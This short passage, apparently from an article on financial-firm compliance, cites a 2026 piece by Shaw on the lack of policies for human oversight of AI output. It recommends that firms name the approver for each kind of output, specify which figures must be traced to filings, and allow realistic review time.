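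Many financial firms haven't yet decided who should check AI output. In August 2026, Shaw wrote in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few had adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, even though they were using it more than ever. A useful policy would name the person who approves each kind of output and specify which figures that person must trace to the filing. It would also allow enough time, because a reviewer can't properly check 127 claims in ten minutes.
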